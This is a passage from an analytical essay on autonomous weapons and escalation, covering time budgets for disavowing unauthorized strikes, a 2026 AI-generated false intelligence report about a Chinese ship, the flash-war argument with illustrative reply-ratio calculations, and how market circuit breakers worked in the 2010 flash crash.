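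Perimeter would have made a disavowal almost useless. It was meant for use if the leaders in Moscow were dead, so an American president trying to explain an unauthorized launch might have had no Soviet leader to talk to.

Elsewhere, people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and automation mostly transmits their orders. Horowitz notes that France, Britain, China and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. How much this helps depends on how the person decides. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch during the false alarm, judged that his computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer with a more impressive machine might defer to it, a tendency known as automation bias.

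An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and detection, confirmation and the launch procedure take up much of that time. This may leave a president ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads arrive. If he is willing to absorb the attack first, and survives it, he can take hours to decide how to respond.

### What Directive 3000.09 limits

The directive requires a weapon to finish within its intended time and area, or else stop or request more input. This rule would help end the patrol-boat attack after the sixth hour or outside the box, limiting how long a faulty weapon could keep shooting. But the directive sets no minimum delay before a weapon may return fire, so a drone that fired back within a second could still comply.

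The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. Its rule on time and area therefore does not cover a program that breaks into foreign networks, even though such a program can move between countries far more easily than a drone can.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The yearly review is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security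 reported that the update was still pending in late July. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, apparently without a public revision, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies its autonomous weapons policy. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). So a foreign government cannot tell from published policy how quickly American systems would respond to a stray shot, and Washington probably knows even less about China's systems.

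### When travel sets the pace

How much recallable travel a reply includes depends on the weapon. The distances and speeds below are illustrative.

| Means of reply | Assumed journey | Travel time | Can somebody call it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation through existing access | Any distance | Under a second | No |
| Short-range drone | 10 km at 150 km/h | 4 min | Yes, while the link works |
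| Strike aircraft | 500 km at 900 km/h | 33 min | Yes, until it releases its weapons |
| Ballistic missile | 500 km | About 6 min | No |
| Intercontinental missile | 10,000 km | About 30 min | No |

Aircraft leave the most time, as in the *Liberty* incident. Even if a computer ordered them to take off the moment the patrol boat sank, the drone's government would have half an hour to detect and disavow the attack.

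With missiles, the pace of an engagement depends on the decision to launch. An intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight time matters only to the country under attack, whose leaders may feel they have to decide how to respond before the warheads land. An unauthorized long-range missile launch is therefore hard to disavow, because the other side is under pressure to respond quickly and cannot recall its missiles once it launches them.

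Cyber operations have both the longest and the shortest response times. Breaking into a well-defended network can take weeks or months, so a state that starts breaking in only after an attack cannot respond quickly, however good its software. But if it got in during peacetime and left a tool behind, it can respond in under a second.

### Three time budgets

In each of these examples, country A's system acts without authority, and country B may reply. The numbers are assumptions about a government that wants to explain itself and has working communications. A real crisis could easily double them.

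| | Drone clash | Network intrusion | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 min | 48 h | 1 min |
| Identifying | 15 min | 12 h | 5 min |
| Deciding | 20 min | 6 h | 10 min |
| Sending | 5 min | 1 h | 5 min |
| Stopping, in parallel | 2 min | 8 h | 5 min (until impact) |
| Being believed | 15 min | 24 h | 20 min |
| Time needed | 56 min | 91 h | 41 min |
| Time available if B's reply is automated | 5 s | 10 min | 2 min |
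| Time available if B's leaders decide | 3 h | 8 days | 60 min |

In the drone clash, A's drone shoots down one of B's over a land border. If B's leaders decide on the reply, A has more than two hours to spare. If B's other drones automatically return fire after five seconds, A cannot prevent it. Even if A did everything ten times as fast, it would need five minutes and 36 seconds.

But B's drones can only hit what is near them. After they fire, B's leaders still have to decide whether to bomb the airfield that A's drone came from, and A's explanation reaches them in time for that decision. This assumes that the shooting between the drones does not escalate by itself, which is the danger described in the flash-war argument.

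An autonomous hacking agent that A sent to map a foreign company's network gets into the command network of B's air defences. A notices after 48 hours, which is optimistic compared with the weeks OpenAI took in the Medicare case, though a military operator would presumably watch its agent more closely. A's disavowal reaches B 91 hours after the intrusion begins. B needs three days to notice, four to trace the intruder and one to decide, a total of 192 hours, so the disavowal arrives with 101 hours to spare. If B instead has software that detects the intruder after ten minutes and immediately counter-attacks, the counter-attack hits A before A knows about the intrusion. Noticing takes up more than half of A's 91 hours, and cutting it to one hour would reduce the total to 44.

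The eight-day figure for B applies to a calm week. If B's officers found the intruder during a crisis, they might mistake it for the start of an attack meant to blind their radars, and respond within the hour.

Suppose a missile crew in A fires a conventional ballistic missile without orders at an air base 500 kilometres away in B. The missile has no self-destruct mechanism, so A cannot stop it. The launch is hard to miss and easy to identify, so nearly half of the 41 minutes A needs is spent getting B to believe the disavowal. If B's leaders assess the damage and launch their own ballistic missiles after an hour, A has 19 minutes to spare. If they instead send aircraft that fly for 40 minutes before releasing their weapons, the margin grows to 59 minutes. If they fear that more missiles are coming and launch at five minutes, before the first one lands, A is 36 minutes too late. Automating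 B's launch to happen after two minutes would make little difference, because A would then be 39 minutes too late.

Better technology on A's side would close only part of these gaps. If software noticed and identified every unauthorized act instantly, A would still need 40 minutes in the drone clash and 35 after the missile launch, because people have to decide what to admit and other people have to believe it. A would need 32 hours for the intrusion, where stopping the agent would then take longer than deciding on a disavowal and sending it. An automated reply would come sooner in all three cases. If B's leaders decided whether to reply, instead of the reply being automatic, A would have enough time in all three examples even if its own performance did not improve.

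### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A slow operation can still bring two countries close to a clash when the reason for it comes from a machine. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed that the report was false in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN that September.

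Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account in which an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it and discovered the error.

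The details rest on anonymous sources. According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, four people told CNN of the plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not learn what the cargo actually was. The published accounts also omit the number of hours between the report and the review, the figure a time budget would need most.

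The military planned the boarding, so if it had gone ahead it would have been an authorized act based on a false belief, closer to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade than to a drone firing on its own. Washington could not have told Beijing that nobody had ordered the boarding, and would have had to explain that a chatbot had misread a cargo list. Beijing had rejected Washington's explanation in 1999 that the embassy was bombed because of an out-of-date map.

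The operation left time for a review because ships and aircraft move slowly and people had to board, but that time did not guarantee a review. The standard format gave officers no sign that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion, and they began preparing as they would have for any other report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with these tools described no single standard for checking the tools' output. One of CNN's sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

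Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident deserves more attention than speculation about rogue AI. He also argues that it could have led to human extinction, which goes too far. A boarding party is several steps from a nuclear war, and leaders in Washington and Beijing could have stopped at each one, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Biddle's reminder that people were supervising the AI throughout is more useful. The supervisors had far longer than the Patriot crew's one minute and still nearly missed the mistake.

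### Time that automation can buy

Automation can give leaders more time or less, depending on which step it speeds up. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that well-designed systems could process information quickly, pass on leaders' wishes faster and make accidents less likely, which would leave leaders more time to think in a crisis. They also warn that the need to fight at machine speed and too much trust in machines could cause unintended escalation.

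Detecting an unauthorized shot sooner has almost no downside for the government that must disavow it. If a drone automatically reported every shot along with the permission it had relied on, officials could begin the disavowal within a minute. For the government under attack, the greatest help is probably a defence that works. If B's interceptors destroy A's stray missile in the air, B has no deaths to avenge and no urgent fear for its remaining aircraft, so its leaders can wait for A's call. A state could therefore automate interception and leave counter-attack to human decision. It would have to accept some risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, as a Patriot battery did to a British Tornado in 2003. Interception and counter-attack are also hard to separate for drones, since a drone may protect another by firing at the boat or aircraft that threatens it, and that shot looks much like a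 counter-attack.

Commanders can also use the time they save to act sooner. NDTV reported that the US military, in its April 2026 targeting doctrine, expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations". If software saves an hour of analysis and the commander strikes an hour earlier, the political leader gains no extra time.

Horowitz expects the choice to depend largely on whether a nuclear-armed state trusts its forces to survive a first strike. If it does, it can wait and has little reason to automate its response. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground will be tempted to automate, and that is also the government a rival would most urgently need to reach to explain an accident. He admits there is not yet enough evidence to test this, since armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

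## The flash-war argument

The flash-war argument is that each automatic reply could set off others, and an exchange of fire between drones could grow into a battle before anyone in either capital had heard of the first shot. In the drone clash, country A had more than two hours to spare if B's leaders chose the reply, but that assumed the drones on the border would stop after a few shots.

### Where the idea comes from

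Analysts first discussed the danger as a question of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies new military technologies, had been writing about it since the 2000s. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for diplomats, listed strategic stability among the important questions that autonomous weapons raise. Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, then proposed how such weapons could undermine it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argued that the weapons would spread easily, because software is easy to copy, and that in a crisis they could start or widen a war nobody wanted.

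Paul Scharre did much to popularize the term "flash war". He used it as the title of Part IV of *Army of None*. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he compared the danger to stock market flash crashes, in which prices tumble within minutes, and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes flash wars among the new risks that analysts expect from military AI.

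In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre described thousands of drones facing each other along a front and responding to each other's moves. Their commanders would be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time. He thought this was several decades away.

### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true at once:

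1. Both sides let their systems return fire without human approval.
2. The systems meet in a crisis although nobody has tested how they react to each other.
3. Each reply triggers, on average, more than one further reply.
4. People are too slow to stop the exchange.

An unauthorized shot could start a flash war, but Altmann and Sauer suggest that lesser events could too, such as a glint of sunlight that a sensor registers as a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a simple malfunction.

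Altmann and Sauer base the first premise on the advantage of speed. An armed force can keep a person involved only where a few seconds' delay in communication, or a few minutes' thought, would not make it lose the fight. Two drone swarms flying close to each other in a crisis don't have that much time. A swarm that waits for permission may be destroyed before it can use its weapons, so its software has to evade or counter-attack within a split second. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism doesn't work if only one side has autonomous weapons, because nothing on the other side replies at the same speed.

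The second premise is hard to dispute, because an air force can test its own drones for years but can't test how they interact with the enemy's.

Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and people had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer fear that faster weapons would remove that time. They also point out that during the market crash of May 2010, an authority with power over every trader could suspend trading, but no authority can order two states to stop shooting.

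The third premise gets the least support. Altmann and Sauer argue that the interaction of two swarms would be unpredictable and could therefore escalate. But an unpredictable exchange could also end after two shots. Whether it grows depends on how many further shots each shot triggers on average, and neither the speed of the weapons nor the novelty of the software determines that.

### How the reply ratio works

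Call that number the reply ratio, r: the average number of further engagements that one engagement triggers automatically. The first shot triggers r replies, these trigger r × r more, and so on until people intervene. If n rounds are completed before then,

expected engagements = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

n = time people need to intervene ÷ length of one round

Suppose a round takes ten seconds and people need five minutes, so n is 30. One stray shot then leads to about 1,420 engagements if the reply ratio is 1.2, and about five if it is 0.8.

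| Reply ratio | People intervene after 1 min | After 2½ min | After 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 16 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 87 | 1,420 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,310 | 575,000 |

These ratios are invented, and the formula is only an illustration. No pair of armies could supply 575,000 engagements, and a real ratio would fall as the weapons ran out. But the table shows why warnings about speed alone are incomplete. If the ratio is below one, the total levels off however long people take to intervene. At 0.8, it would still be about five after an hour. Speed matters much more when the ratio is above one, where halving the time to intervene can cut the total from 1,420 engagements to 87.

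The ratio r depends on fairly ordinary decisions, such as where each side keeps its drones. If 12 drones can see each shot and each has a 10% chance of answering it, r is 1.2. If both sides pull a third of their drones out of range without changing the software, eight are left to answer and r drops to 0.8.

The two sides can also have different ratios, in which case escalation depends on the product of the two. Altmann and Sauer give an example from Amazon, where the price of an out-of-print biology textbook rose to $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, presumably to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Neither rule looks alarming by itself, but together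 they raised both prices by about 27% per cycle, even though one program always undercut the other. The climb took weeks, long enough for a person to intervene, but neither seller was watching. One of them eventually stepped in, before anyone had bought the book.

Because the two sides' response rates multiply, one side can sometimes prevent runaway growth without the other's help. Suppose B's drones answer each shot with an average of 1.5. If A's do the same, the exchange grows out of control. If A sets its drones to answer with 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies away after roughly 20 engagements. This restraint puts A at a disadvantage, since B fires about 12 of those shots and A only eight.

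Experts in a tabletop wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, reached a similar conclusion. Breaking Defense (2024), a defence news site, reported that they favoured new safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then ignored them, because the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms. This was the players' judgement rather than a measured result, and the rules they discussed were largely about avoiding collisions.

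An average can also mislead, because systems capable of a runaway exchange will often not produce one. Suppose the number of replies to each shot follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for such counts, with a mean of 1.2. Then about 69% of exchanges die out, usually within a few shots, and the remaining 31% average about 4,500 engagements. There is about a 15% chance that five separate border clashes would all die out, so a general who had seen this happen would have some reason for confidence, but less than he might think.

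### What is left to disavow

A shot is harder to disavow once it has led to 1,419 others. In the example with a ratio of 1.2, A's weapons carry out about 775 of the engagements and B's about 645. Only A's first shot was unauthorized. A's commanders had permitted the rest of A's shots in advance when they set their drones to return fire, so A can't truthfully disavow them.

B also has to explain its 645 attacks. It was fired on first, but its commanders had permitted them all without reviewing any, and some may have killed people who had nothing to do with the clash.

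Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation that are mixed together here. Escalation is accidental if the state didn't intend the act, as when a weapon malfunctions. It is inadvertent if the state intended the act but didn't know it would cross the other side's red line. A's first shot is accidental. The automatic replies are closer to inadvertent, because commanders on both sides chose the rule that produced them without foreseeing their combined effect.

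A flash war also changes the time budget. Noticing becomes easy because a battle is obvious, but identifying becomes much harder. Investigators have to find one faulty shot among hundreds of proper ones, and the two sides may dispute the order of events. If jamming has thrown their clocks 15 seconds apart, comparing their logs can make B's first reply appear to come before the shot that provoked it. Each government would then have honestly kept records showing that the other side fired first.

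Stopping is the step that differs most between a single stray shot and an exchange of fire. After a single shot, A can ground its drones and offer that as proof of good faith. During an exchange, A's drones are also defending each other, and if A alone orders them to stop, B's may keep shooting at them. A unilateral halt is therefore a more convincing signal during an exchange, but far more dangerous for A's drones.

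The two governments might do better to leave blame for later. A can propose that both sides cease fire at a given minute, and B can accept even if it believes nothing A says about the first shot. Leaders could make this proposal within minutes because it doesn't depend on the investigators' findings. It could stop the return fire, though not before it had begun.

### What wargames have tested

Advocates of the argument most readily cite a wargame run by RAND, an American research organization. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined how crises between conventional forces might change when machines make some of the decisions. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Wong and her co-authors also concluded that machines would probably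 be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

The game is evidence that people who play the sequence through find it conceivable, but it is weak evidence of how likely the sequence is. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended wargames with further scenarios. With only one game, nobody can tell whether the players would have escalated anyway with slower weapons, and people in a game about thinking machines may expect the machines to cause trouble. A game of this kind also doesn't yield a reply ratio, because its designers decide how the imaginary weapons respond to fire.

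War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likens an analytic wargame to a scientific experiment, because its designers control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis. A stronger test of the flash-war argument would require them to run the same crisis repeatedly, with automated replies in some games and a compulsory ten-minute wait in others, and count the engagements.

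Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came closer to that design in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop game to represent remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. But they wanted to know how well the vehicles would fight in a company-sized battle that had already begun, so the game had no political leaders who might have preferred to avoid fighting.

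Other studies address related questions. Altmann and Sauer cite a 2016 CNAS wargame to support the claim that governments use force more readily when they have no crews to lose. That tendency would produce more first shots, but it has nothing to do with the speed of the replies. Kenneth Payne's simulated crises proceeded in turns, so they could not test speed. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, works through five imagined crises between the United States and an adversary. Such scenarios can clarify what might go wrong, but their author chooses the outcomes.

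### The missing military example

The flash-war literature contains no documented battlefield case, which would be better evidence than any game. The runaway interactions that Altmann and Sauer describe are all commercial: the textbook, the 2010 crash and the smaller market crashes since. In his interview, Scharre discussed the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but in those an automated system hit friendly aircraft whose weapons did not respond automatically.

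Opposing automated systems may have escalated against each other without the public learning of it. For example, two intrusion-detection programs could have acted against each other for a minute inside a military network, and their owners would have had little reason to announce it.

The lack of examples offers little reassurance, because the argument's first premise has been false in most wars so far and the mechanism has had few chances to occur. Scharre notes that navies and armies have had automated air defences for decades but have seldom used them in automatic mode in an actual conflict. When he spoke, tens of thousands of drones were flying over the front in Ukraine, but people were controlling most of them remotely, and drones that need a pilot for every attack can't produce a flash war, however many there are.

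### Commanders who distrust their weapons

Horowitz doubts that the first premise will hold where it would do the most harm. He argues that many predictions of machine-speed escalation depend on states acting against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. The difficulty of fully validating critical systems that contain AI is already a major obstacle to adopting them in the American armed forces. A cheap drone on a border patrol won't get the same scrutiny as the nuclear weapons he writes about, where a mistake would do the most harm and caution is greatest.

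There are signs of similar caution outside the nuclear field. Scharre found a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center expect senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are opaque. Even Altmann and Sauer accept that commanders have a selfish reason for restraint, since a faulty autonomous weapon could kill their own troops faster than anyone could stop it.

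The usual answer is that competition will weaken this caution. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only in fields that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how to compete. That May, he asked "how would we respond?" if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly (quoted in Scharre, 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*).

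If one side's drones wait 30 seconds for approval and the other side's fire within one second, the slower side loses its drones before using them. It can accept the losses, keep its drones out of range or remove the wait. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed and says he doesn't know how anyone would put a speed limit on warfare.

Horowitz himself gives reasons why caution might fail. He thinks people often trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after early failures, and only with experience about as much as it deserves. He sees the greatest risk if enthusiasm is strong enough to put a system into service while it still has serious safety and reliability problems. He also expects authoritarian governments, like the rival Work worried about, to have a motive that democracies mostly lack, because a ruler who fears a coup may prefer machines to soldiers who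 could turn on him.

Competition tempts governments to remove human control, but they can resist for a long time. Ten years after Work's remarks, a Pentagon official still insisted on a person in the loop, even though the new targeting doctrine allowed for complete autonomy in future wars. Nobody has shown whether competition will eventually overcome this resistance.

But a flash war could start even if commanders delegated to machines only the decision to return fire, and navies have delegated a version of that decision since 1980. It could also start with weapons that nobody has reason to distrust. Each of the two textbook sellers used a program that followed its rule exactly. A general could test his drones thoroughly and correctly find no fault in them, and the danger would still lie in how they interact with the enemy's.

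### Limited range and limited ammunition

The supply of weapons limits how large the battle can get. Suppose A and B each have 100 drones near the border and each drone can fire once, so at most 200 engagements can happen. With a reply ratio of 1.2, the battle reaches this limit in the twentieth round, 3 minutes and 20 seconds after the first shot. The limit keeps the battle far below 1,420 engagements, but people who need five minutes to intervene would still be too late, because both fleets would already have fired everything they had.

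That might end the conflict, or it might give both sides a new reason to hurry, because each would have an undefended border and fear that the other would reload first.

Distance protects people better than ammunition limits do. Horowitz notes that an attacker targeting nuclear missiles on a mobile launcher has to find the launcher, pass its position to a weapon and get the weapon there, and by then the launcher may have driven away. Travel time also slows an exchange of fire. If the drones start ten kilometres apart and need four minutes to reach each other, they complete only one round in the five minutes that people need. At a ratio of 1.2, that makes an average of 2.2 engagements instead of 1,420. A government worried about flash wars could reduce the risk considerably by keeping its drones farther from its neighbour's.

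This works only while the forces are apart. Altmann and Sauer's scenario begins after both governments have sent swarms close to each other because they expect a war. Larger aircraft can also carry small drones most of the way, as the US military showed in October 2016 when fighter jets released a swarm of 103.

Computer networks offer even less protection. An attack through access the attacker already has arrives almost instantly, and the attacker can copy a program without limit. But attackers can run out of ways in, because a defender who has seen an intrusion usually closes the gap that allowed it. Cyber exchanges are therefore limited too, though hardly anyone outside the intelligence services could say where the limit is.

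### Leaders who decide whether to widen a war

Even if all the premises hold and 200 drones are destroyed along the border in less than four minutes, the battle isn't yet a war. Somebody in B still has to order the bombing of A's airfields, and unless B has automated that decision too, its leaders can refuse, as Kennedy did over the missile site in Cuba. Horowitz's remark that leaders avoid tying their own hands applies most strongly here, because a leader may let a drone defend itself and still insist on deciding personally whether his country goes to war.

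Altmann and Sauer's work suggests in reply that the leaders would be choosing under worse conditions, with heavy losses, little reliable information and a strong suspicion that the other side had planned it all. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on quick intuition than on slow reasoning, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may also adopt riskier nuclear arrangements beforehand, such as launching on warning or letting local commanders fire without further orders.

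Leaders can also weaken their own control on purpose. The players in RAND's game put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. If real leaders do the same by switching on automatic replies, the reply ratio will rise during a crisis, when a stray shot is most likely to look deliberate.

Scharre worries about the orders leaders give before any shooting starts. In a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not to start a war. The instruction is vague, but a sensible officer understands that he should tolerate a great deal before firing. Scharre isn't sure that an AI system would understand the consequences the same way. A programmer turning the order into a rule must decide how many hits a drone should take before it shoots back, and that decision largely sets the reply ratio.

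Together, the objections make a flash battle much more believable than a flash war. Two swarms at close range could plausibly destroy each other before anyone intervened. For the battle to become a war, either a leader would have to choose escalation or the fighting would have to damage something so important that leaders had to decide quickly what to do. Horowitz points to one possible example, the command systems that some nuclear-armed states may use for both conventional and nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a fast defeat need not push them into using nuclear weapons. But if a drone's automatic reply destroyed a radar or an antenna that also served B's nuclear forces, B's leaders would have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack was beginning, and A might not know that it had hit anything important.

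## How circuit breakers stop a market, and what they fail to stop

On 6 May 2010, during the market crash that Altmann and Sauer compare to a flash war, a computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in one futures contract for five seconds, and the price stopped falling. Markets have used many other circuit breakers since, with mixed results, and some may have made a fall worse.

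### 6 May 2010, by the clock

Share prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greece's debts. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed the afternoon in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010):

- 2:32 p.m.: a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion.
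- 2:41 to 2:44: high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of these contracts and began selling them on. The price fell by about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: the same firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them back and forth among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
- 2:45:28: the CME's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds.
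- 2:45:33: trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
- About 3:00: most shares were back near their earlier prices.

The mutual fund company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When the fast firms traded contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though hardly anyone new was buying. Just before the pause, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

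The fall spread to individual shares, where no exchange-wide pause stopped it. Many trading firms had set their programs to shut off if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. While they checked, sell orders kept arriving and almost nobody was left to buy. Some orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that a firm posts when it doesn't want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

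Each of those firms acted prudently, but together they removed the buyers from the market. The CME's pause avoided this because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time. The market-wide breaker of the time never triggered, because it required a 10% fall and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%.

### How much to blame on the machines

The regulators' staff blamed the fall on a combination of an already nervous market, an automated program that sold a very large position without regard to price, and that program's interaction with other firms' fast programs, which used up the available buyers. They did not claim that high-frequency traders had started the fall.

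*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's own trading records, cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. The study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause it. They traded that day as they had on the previous three days, in large volumes and without holding much for long. But a program can behave normally and still make an abnormal market worse, much as both textbook sellers' programs followed their rules.

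The CME objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company. It said the company's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

In 2015 American prosecutors accused another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make the market look weaker than it was. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Although regulators had time-stamped records of every trade, they took almost five months to publish an explanation, which others were still revising five years later.

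### Why five seconds were enough

The CME's system paused trading at 2:45:28 without anyone needing to explain what was happening. The system stops trading when the orders already waiting would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, it executes no trades but still accepts new orders and cancellations.

Suppose orders to sell 1,000 contracts arrive within one second, and orders to buy 1,000 arrive over the next four. In a continuous market, the sellers use up the few buyers already there and drive the price down before the others appear. If the exchange waits five seconds, it can match the two groups close to the old price. The buyers can be programs that follow simple rules, such as buying a futures contract when it is cheaper than the shares it represents.

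The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the price rose. This suggests the market recovered because buyers returned, not because the selling ended. But this is only one event, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In May 2010, the market was temporarily short of buyers at 2:45, and traders had no news to digest. If a government had just defaulted, traders would have had to read the announcement and work out what their holdings were worth, and no program could have done that for them in five seconds.

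### The American rules

American exchanges now combine very short pauses with longer ones. SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) recounts that the rules for individual shares come from a plan the exchanges filed in 2011 in response to the crash. The exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and must prevent trades outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share must pause trading in it for five minutes.

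Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Length | Who can make use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini pause of 2010 | Waiting orders would move the price too far | 5 seconds | Programs |
| Share stuck at the edge of its band | Best price reaches the limit | Up to 15 seconds | Programs, perhaps an alert trader |
| Pause in one share | Price still stuck after 15 seconds | 5 minutes | Traders and risk managers |
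| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7%, and again at 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes | The same people, and their superiors |
| Market closure | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day | Boards, regulators and governments |

During the pauses that last seconds, programs can withdraw old orders and send new ones. In five minutes, a risk manager can find out whether a price is real but would hardly have time to consult a board. Even the 15-minute halt is much shorter than the 56 minutes that country A needed to disavow its drone's attack in the invented drone clash.

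The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, produced by the operators of the price bands, found no need to change the bands' width. The main change in 2026 is to overnight trading. Some exchanges have permission to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, and on 5 August the SEC approved price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expected to introduce on 6 December. The overnight bands are much wider, running from 20% below the lower of two recent prices to 20% above the higher, and trading in a share does not pause automatically when its price reaches the edge.

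The SEC considered this suitable for a market with few traders. A five-minute pause at two in the morning might not bring in any more buyers. The listing exchange can still halt trading in a share if it sees a need, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night, so that trading resumes when more people are at work.

### Checks before an order, cancellation after a trade

A broker can block a bad order before it reaches the exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block orders that look erroneous or exceed a set credit or capital limit. But brokers choose many of the limits themselves. Merrill Lynch set some so high that they stopped nothing, and it caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to Markets Media's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock it allowed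 single orders of up to five million shares, far more than the stock's daily trading volume.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. On the evening of 6 May 2010, they decided to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 that afternoon got the share back, but one who had sold for $17 did not. The rules let the exchanges choose a threshold after the event that was higher than the published one. SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) criticized how they chose 60%, a process that traders found unclear and that added to the confusion.

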